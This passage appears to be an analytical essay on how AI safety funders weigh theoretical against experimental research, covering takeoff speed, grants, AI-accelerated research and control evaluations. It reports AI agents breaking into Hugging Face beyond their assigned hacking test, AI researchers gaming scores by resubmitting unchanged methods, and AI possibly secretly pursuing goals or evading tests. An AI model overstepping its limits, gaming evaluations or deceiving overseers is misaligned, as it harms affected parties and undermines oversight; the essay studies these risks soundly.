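A *control evaluation* is a game between two teams. The red team decides how an AI assumed to be treacherous will behave, and tries to cause harm before anyone switches the AI off. The blue team has to get useful work out of the AI, or at least catch it trying to cause harm. The game tests whether the blue team's safeguards would work even if the AI were trying to defeat them.

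These experiments weaken the connection between takeoff speed and the value of empirical work, because researchers who can produce the failure in advance can test repeatedly before takeoff begins. But a failure made on purpose may differ from one that arises by itself, so researchers may learn to catch the wrong thing. A funder who expected a fast takeoff could still have chosen the projects Open Philanthropy favoured if she thought the artificial failures were realistic enough.

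### The case for theory in the same call

Open Philanthropy's staff gave two motives for the 2025 call that lead to different kinds of research. One was that AI might automate most knowledge work within a few years and would have to stay under human control. The staff thought researchers could prepare for this by studying the worst behaviour of existing models and by producing misalignment in the laboratory.

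The other was that human-level AI could itself do AI research, which might speed up progress until AI far exceeded human ability. Most existing safety techniques rely on the AI being unable to completely outsmart its overseers. The staff doubted that the remaining problems were just difficult engineering, and asked for fundamental research towards "a more principled theory of the behavior of our AI systems".

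This is the closest the call came to a view on takeoff, and it gives no length of time. The call's argument for theory depends on how capable AI becomes, not on how fast. Techniques that fail against a superintelligence would also fail if it arrived after ten years of gradual progress, although people would then have longer to replace them.

In the one theoretical area among their favourites, the staff wanted methods that would use a model's internal workings to estimate the probability of disastrous misbehaviour, without having to find an example. Suppose a model misbehaves disastrously once in ten million requests. Testers who try a million requests have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if the public then sends a billion requests a day, the model will misbehave about a hundred times daily. Researchers can check such a method on behaviour that is only moderately rare, where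 brute-force testing still gives the right answer, before they trust it on behaviour too rare to test.

Such theory is about existing neural networks, unlike MIRI's foundational theory. The staff were much less welcoming to work like MIRI's. They were willing to consider research on the nature of agency, but warned that the bar would be high because the topic had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". They also said they might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones, and preferred applicants who could connect their ideas to experiments. They did not cite timelines or takeoff speed among their reasons.

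They also wrote that, wherever possible, it was more sensible to answer questions about today's models with thorough experiments than with mathematics. They made an exception for questions that experiments can't settle, such as whether any possible input would make a model do something terrible. They expected theory to become more necessary as AI advanced, but still wanted researchers to check their theorems' assumptions against real networks.

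### Theory with other people's money

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, and UK AISI had announced its first 60 grants. UK AISI explained that methods that work for today's models might stop working as systems become more capable. DSIT, the British science ministry, said in its press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the 60 projects were in eight countries, and promised a second round that summer.

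The Alignment Project funds research well beyond chatbot testing, in fields including game theory, cryptography, economics, cognitive science and computational complexity, which is the study of how much computation a problem needs. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it said it wanted to support conceptual approaches that people could pursue outside the leading AI companies. In a passage quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said that progress towards AGI might depend on fundamental breakthroughs that would change the alignment problem, so it was important to fund work that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale".

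That reason is about paradigm continuity, and it points the opposite way from most of the others in this period. OpenAI had written in 2023 that its best safety work came from its most capable models. The two views are consistent because OpenAI has those models and outside researchers mostly don't. By paying outsiders to work on ideas its own staff would neglect, OpenAI followed something like Shlegeris's advice from 2022.

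The project's other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. ARIA is a British government agency for ambitious research and has its own programme called Safeguarded AI.

Foundational theory has also kept some support from smaller philanthropic funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave MIRI money in 2019, asks outside "recommenders" to assess applicants. One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, published *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), a guide for donors with a separate section on organisations that do mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations. He warned that he hadn't had time to investigate every promising application seriously and had relied on rules of thumb. The guide is evidence of what one recommender thought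 worth supporting, not of which grants the fund made.

EA Funds, which also runs the Long-Term Future Fund, has started a Transformative AI Fund for early-stage work on technical safety and governance. It argues that most of the grants will achieve little, but an occasional great success will justify the rest. A donor could use the same argument to support a speculative theory or a speculative experiment.

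### A billion dollars a year

By 2026 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was spending far more. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

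The first reason was that timelines had shortened, and many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years. The programme head had also come to expect it sooner because of faster progress, AI that writes software by itself, AI companies' growing revenue and personal experience of using AI. But they were uncertain, and thought most of the work would be worth doing even if it took much longer for transformative AI to arrive. The post doesn't mention how long takeoff might last.

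The second reason was that a wave of new donations might be coming. Organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money that arrives in two years. This applies the serial-time argument to organisations instead of proofs. Coefficient Giving is trying to build new organisations before the donations arrive, which partly addresses Forethought's worry that new organisations could not use tens of billions of dollars in two years.

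The post gives the size of four grants or renewals:

| Recipient | Amount | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Theory and experiments on alignment |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Experiments, especially on controlling untrustworthy AI |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Data and forecasts about AI progress |
| Institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million to start | Bringing leading mathematicians into AI safety |

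The largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made went to Resolution, a nonprofit that emphasises theory. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at UK AISI, and Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in pure mathematics, started it with several colleagues. They said superintelligence might come in the next few years, and thought AI companies' experiments were unlikely to give anyone good reason to be confident before training it.

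Resolution would like to prove that a training method becomes safe with enough training. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, so Resolution will prove results under certain assumptions about training and try to make real training match them as closely as possible. In *debate*, for instance, a mathematician might prove that two AIs playing as well as possible would give honest answers. That proof is useless if ordinary training never gets them to play that way, so other researchers have to study where training leads. Taylor's 2016 agenda aimed at similar guarantees and had the same difficulty with assumptions that real systems don't meet.

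According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. The founders believe they can work fast because AI systems can now do some of the research. Without that belief, a short timeline would be a reason against their plan, as it was against MIRI's plan.

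### Other explanations for the growth of experiments

Open Philanthropy's plans in 2025 gave a much larger share to experiments than to theory. Shorter timelines are an obvious explanation, and four others would predict much the same split.

More capable models made new experiments possible. Nobody in 2016 could have run a control evaluation on an AI agent that writes software, because no such agent existed. A funder who had always preferred experiments, and whose forecasts never changed, would have paid for more of them once there was more to test. But the same models also shortened people's timelines. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI programme counted AI that writes software among the reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner, and many of the new experiments study such AI. Funding would therefore have moved to experiments at about the same time whether the cause was more capable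 models or shorter timelines.

Experiments may also be easier to judge. Open Philanthropy's staff acknowledged in 2025 that their list was biased towards areas their evaluators knew, and they doubted their ability to assess work on agency. Staff time is the main limit on Coefficient Giving's spending, so research that takes long to evaluate is at a disadvantage. But theory was already hard to judge when Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI in 2016, so this difficulty explains a lasting preference for experiments better than a shift towards them.

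In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved the money for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution's took six weeks. Theory can't have become that much easier to judge, but the applicants had records that a funder could assess quickly. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and Irving helped develop the training on human feedback that AI companies now use. Coefficient Giving had also simplified its approvals, partly because it expected AI soon. A short timeline may therefore have made it easier to fund theory by well-known researchers without helping unknown theorists.

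The supply of applicants also changed. Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that it had seen many researchers switch into safety, and Mowshowitz had trouble finding worthy applicants in 2021 but found plenty in 2024. If most of the newcomers came from machine learning, a funder could spend more on experiments without changing its standards. Suppose it receives 100 theoretical and 300 experimental proposals and accepts a tenth of each, so theory gets 25% of the grants. If experimental proposals triple to 900 and the acceptance rates stay the same, theory's share falls to 10%.

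Funders also influence who applies. In 2025 Open Philanthropy advised anyone considering several topics to avoid the three it held to a high bar, two of which covered conceptual work or wholly new approaches. If it then received few applications for theoretical work, that would partly reflect its own preferences.

The last explanation is that funders have ties to AI companies. Donors who made their fortunes from neural networks might prefer research that makes neural networks safer to sell. Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI by 2017. In 2026, part of the expected new money depends on the companies' success. Resolution's founders expected a large inflow from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's planned stock market listing, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated the next wave at $40 billion a year, dependent on two listings.

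There is little direct evidence of this, and some evidence points the other way. OpenAI paid for outside theory through the Alignment Project and said it would not influence which projects the fund chose. Resolution's founders thought safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and they stayed outside partly so that they could speak out if they found only obstacles. Company ties may explain the companies' own research better than they explain what philanthropists fund. They could still influence philanthropists indirectly, because a funder who talks mainly to people at AI companies is likely to learn their timelines and their idea of useful research.

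### What the grant records could show

The published totals don't separate theory from experiments. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates spending by funder. For example, it estimates that the donor adviser Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. Its estimate for Coefficient Giving covers only public grants, because the total of the non-public ones is unknown. Coefficient Giving's own annual figures combine technical research with security and efforts to attract people to the field.

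Even with complete data, the split between theory and experiments would depend on how people classified the grants. The four recipients in the table above received about $308 million. Theory got 55% of this if Resolution counts as theory along with Tsimerman's institute, 3% if Resolution counts as experimental, and 29% if Resolution's grant is split evenly. None of these percentages describes Coefficient Giving's spending as a whole, because it picked the four as examples and their grants make up less than a third of the year's expected spending.

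It would help to classify research both by whether it relies on proof or experiment and by whether it concerns existing kinds of system. Some of the apparent move from theory to experiments would then count as a move from theory about any agent to theory about neural networks. The mathematicians at Resolution, for example, do theory about neural networks, whereas MIRI's theory in 2014 was about agents in general.

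To separate the explanations, somebody would need several kinds of record that funders rarely publish:

- *Rejected proposals, with reviewers' scores.* If the share of theory fell only because fewer theorists applied, the acceptance rate for theory would have stayed about the same. If funders found theory hard to judge, reviewers would disagree more about theoretical proposals than about experimental ones.
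- *Dates of access to models.* Irving and his colleagues expect AI companies to withhold some of their best models from outsiders for long periods. If access drives experiments, researchers who get a model late should propose experiments on it late, even if they have the same timelines as everyone else.
- *Each grant-maker's own forecasts, written down before the decision.* Since the staff disagree with one another, people working on the same call with different timelines could be compared.

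In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving to work out what to do if transformative AI comes within a few years, while the other AI teams there allow for a range of dates. If the two groups funded similar mixtures of theory and experiments, the expected date would matter less than funders suppose. If the mixtures differed, timelines might not be the reason, because Zabel's team may have attracted people who already preferred one kind of research.

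No comparable test exists for takeoff. Coefficient Giving gave a date as a reason for its 2026 grants but did not say how long takeoff would last, and Open Philanthropy's staff described an acceleration in 2025 without estimating its length. A grant-maker who expects takeoff to last five weeks and one who expects four years could approve the same grant for backdoor experiments, and the published reasons would not show which view either held.

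## What changes when AI systems do the research

AI companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, which affects both how long takeoff lasts and how quickly researchers can finish a theory. In the *software feedback loop*, better AI helps a company find better training methods, which produce better AI from the same chips. The loop needs no new factories, so a strong one could shorten the rest of a gradual takeoff to months, and people would then have to rely on safety work they had already finished. But AI that speeds up AI research may also speed up alignment research. If AI can finish a theory in three years that would take people 30, theorists who start now may gain very little.

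### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong the loop must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They break the loop into three links:

- *Research to algorithms.* If research effort grows by 1%, algorithms eventually become about 1% more efficient.
- *Algorithms to AI.* If algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, AI gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
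- *AI to research.* If AI gains one point, research effort grows by some unknown percentage.

The loop sustains itself if each extra point adds more than about 15% (1 divided by 6.5) to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely an overestimate.

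At 9% per point, the loop has a strength of about 0.56. If a company permanently raises its research effort by 10%, its algorithms become 10% more efficient. The better AI then adds another 5.6%, which adds 3.2%, and so on, until the total reaches about 23%. The loop more than doubles the effect of the original effort before the gains run out. If its strength were 1 or more, the gains would continue indefinitely.

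The loop can also weaken as AI improves. Ideas are of little use until tested, and testing takes chips. AI may also improve some parts of training and not others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only 49.5%. Training time, which the AI Futures Project added to its model in August 2026, also limits the loop. The Decoder describes a test in which METR gave six AI models a small training task that people had already made 33 times faster. The models made only small contributions.

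In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists who built the model did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues thought that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration was more likely in skills whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. AI research could then speed up enormously while world output barely changed, so Christiano's economic test would not detect the speedup.

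### Anthropic's pace of progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI and described the model as far from able to replace the company's researchers.

By then METR had begun an 11-week investigation, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and it published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still directed the research and mainly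 used AI as an assistant.

These findings may be consistent with Anthropic's. If AI accounts for only slightly more than half of the extra speed, AI alone raised the pace about one and a half times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it, in a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

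On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that Anthropic based this statement on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. Mowshowitz adds that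 someone looking only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed.

A doubled pace does not show that the loop sustains itself, because some causes of the speed-up cannot last long. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Once that share passes 1%, it can't grow 100-fold again. On the other hand, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. If the internal model is less than about 4.5 points better on the index, that doubling would exceed 15% per point. But people's reports of their own productivity are unreliable, and staff time is only one part of research effort.

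For safety research, the number of new models may matter more than the strength of the feedback loop. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. Researchers who need six months to test a model could publish their results after the company had trained several newer ones, assuming they had access to the first one at all.

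Even so, a loop of this strength is a weak reason to return to 30-year theory projects. In the small model used earlier, if takeoff starts in five years, shortening it from four years to six months cuts the value of experiments from 0.57 to 0.18, which is still three times the value of theory. Theory is worth more than experiments only if takeoff lasts less than about seven weeks.

### What a head start is worth

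AI could also make early theory less valuable by doing the same work faster. Suppose a theory needs 30 years of sequential human work, and that in five years AI will be able to do this work at ten times human speed. If people start now, they will have done five years of the work by then, and AI will finish the rest in two and a half years. If nobody starts early, AI will need three years, so the five years of human work bring the theory forward by only six months.

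This changes if AI can't speed up everything. Suppose six of the 30 years go to decisions that people must make at their own pace, such as what the theory should guarantee. The table shows how long the theory takes after the AI arrives.

| What AI speeds up tenfold | No early work | Five years' early work on what AI can speed up | Five years' early work on what it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 years | 3.0 years | 2.5 years | Not applicable |
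| 24 of the 30 years | 8.4 years | 7.9 years | 3.4 years |

If takeoff then lasts four years and AI can speed up all the theory work, the theory will be ready whether or not people worked on it during the five years before takeoff. If AI can speed up only 24 years of the work, the theory will be ready only if people spent those five years on the other six years of work. Early human theory therefore keeps its value to the extent that it settles questions AI will not be able to settle quickly.

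Researchers disagree about how much alignment research AI will be able to do. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* argues that a shortage of human researchers holds the field back and that AI can already do some well-specified research. The founders of Resolution are betting on such help, whereas Christiano's case for thinking ahead assumes that AI will still be poor at conceptual work when people most need it.

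### Experiments on failures people already know

The best evidence of what AI can do in research is about running experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's rules. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and saw its scores on three to five tests of that fault. It then shared the result with the others and tried again.

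The best methods reduced all ten faults with little loss of general ability. They also worked on a test that the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which makes it less likely that the methods only helped models pass particular tests.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the AI methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human ideas, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

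Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the AI could repeatedly revise its methods. The AI's figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which overstates its performance. Researchers at leading companies might also have had better ideas and more time.

A result from Chen and colleagues bears more directly on whether early human work will become redundant. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the AI choose its own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. So for faults that people can already measure, a human idea about how to fix them gave no detectable benefit. People had still contributed the literature that the AI read and the tests it used. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, AI searches for methods, and people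 refine what it finds.

AI can only do this for failures that somebody has noticed and learned to measure. The methods also depended on cheap, quick trials. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when AI works on a task for days, so each trial will take much longer. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get, even though AI helps with both.

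In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. For AI to align its own successors, companies would need to repeat this step with each generation. The result covers only the ten faults. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement survives extensive further training on other tasks.

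### Proofs without readers

Mathematics looks like the part of theory that AI will speed up most. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If checking a manuscript by hand takes a specialist a week, one person would need almost 14 years to check all 722.

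Lean removes most of that burden for the theorem itself, but a computer can't check whether the theorem is about the right thing. If AI proved that a training method produces honest systems, people would still have to ask whether the formal definition of honesty matched what they meant and whether real networks satisfy the assumptions. The same questions about training would apply to Resolution no matter how quickly AI supplied its proofs.

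In MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, a good AI mathematician might find a result like Sawin and Demski's impossibility proof in days, and theorists could then discard bad proposals much sooner. It would be less help in deciding which properties the starting probabilities ought to have, the question that puzzled MIRI's researchers.

### Who judges the work

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people could hand alignment research to AI and end up confident in a dangerous system, even if the AI never tries to deceive them. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that the next is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the next generation, which then helps assess its successor.

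Estimating the risk from a very capable AI involves tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can't observe whether the AI would betray them, so they have to judge how much a test in a safe setting reveals, and they have to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a problem. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all five miss the problem when it is wrong, the chance is about 10%. The overall estimate could therefore be far too optimistic even if each test is sound on its own terms.

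Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI's mistakes will be harder to catch, partly because training rewards AI for work that looks right to people, which leaves the errors people are least likely to see. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could then tell what the test is for. Copies of the same AI are also likely to share blind spots.

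AI systems already sometimes cheat when they do research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their AI proposed. In most of these cases, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Monitors detected these attempts, and none of the methods the study reports came from them. But the research had clear scores, and Chen and colleagues note that their AI was not trying hard to avoid detection.

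In most sciences, researchers correct errors by building on earlier results and finding that some don't work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but experiments and Einstein's theory later led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this process, because researchers might discover an error only after a misaligned AI is in use.

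How worrying this is depends on takeoff speed. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, and people have months to watch it work, many errors of judgement will show up while people can still recover from them. If the software feedback loop produces large jumps faster than people can review the evidence, they will rely on an untested assessment. Bowkis and colleagues want research on training AI to do these tasks reliably the first time, for instance by breaking them into pieces that people can check, but they doubt that existing methods such as debate can handle evidence that rests on shared assumptions.

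When AI systems do the research, the role of human researchers has been compared to that of a funding body assessing the results of its grants. The comparison is not reassuring, because Open Philanthropy's staff doubted their own ability to assess conceptual work on agency. A theory of how to weigh evidence from such work would be useful before AI starts producing it in bulk, and researchers could start on the theory without knowing when takeoff will begin.

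### The July 2026 incident

People who expect a gradual takeoff have always relied on weaker systems failing before stronger ones do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI and METR published reports on the incident in August.

The incident fits the definition of an informative failure. AI did something seriously wrong, outside its assigned test, while it was still too weak to prevent people from investigating and responding. It also changed what people did. Anthropic raised its rating of its models' overall alignment risk from "very low" in July to "low" by September, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express reports that after several such incidents Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for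 a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while the head of Nvidia and President Trump did not.

The incident is some evidence for Dewey's 2017 expectation that failures would reveal gaps in understanding before AI became extremely powerful. It is much weaker evidence for his expectation that researchers would recognise the need for more theory, because tighter limits on what agents can reach during tests would prevent similar break-ins without anyone understanding why the agents ignored the limits they had.

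If Christiano is right that hacking a company for a reward and trying to take over a government are the same behaviour, the incident is a small example of the real danger. But OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task, so their behaviour is better evidence that AI will overstep its limits to reach a goal than that it will seek power for its own sake.

The break-in is good evidence that some dangerous behaviour appears early, but almost no evidence that all of it does. We can't tell from it how often failures stay hidden, because people learn only about the ones that are discovered. A more capable system with the same tendency might avoid discovery, or wait until discovery no longer mattered.

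Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict the failures of each generation of AI from what people knew about the previous one, then checking its predictions against generations that already exist. If the model often missed serious failures, funders would have less reason to expect experiments on today's systems to help predict how later ones will fail. If it did well, that would support such experiments, but only across the gaps between systems that people have already built. None of those systems was able to take over, so the test would not cover the most important step, from systems that can't take over to one that can.
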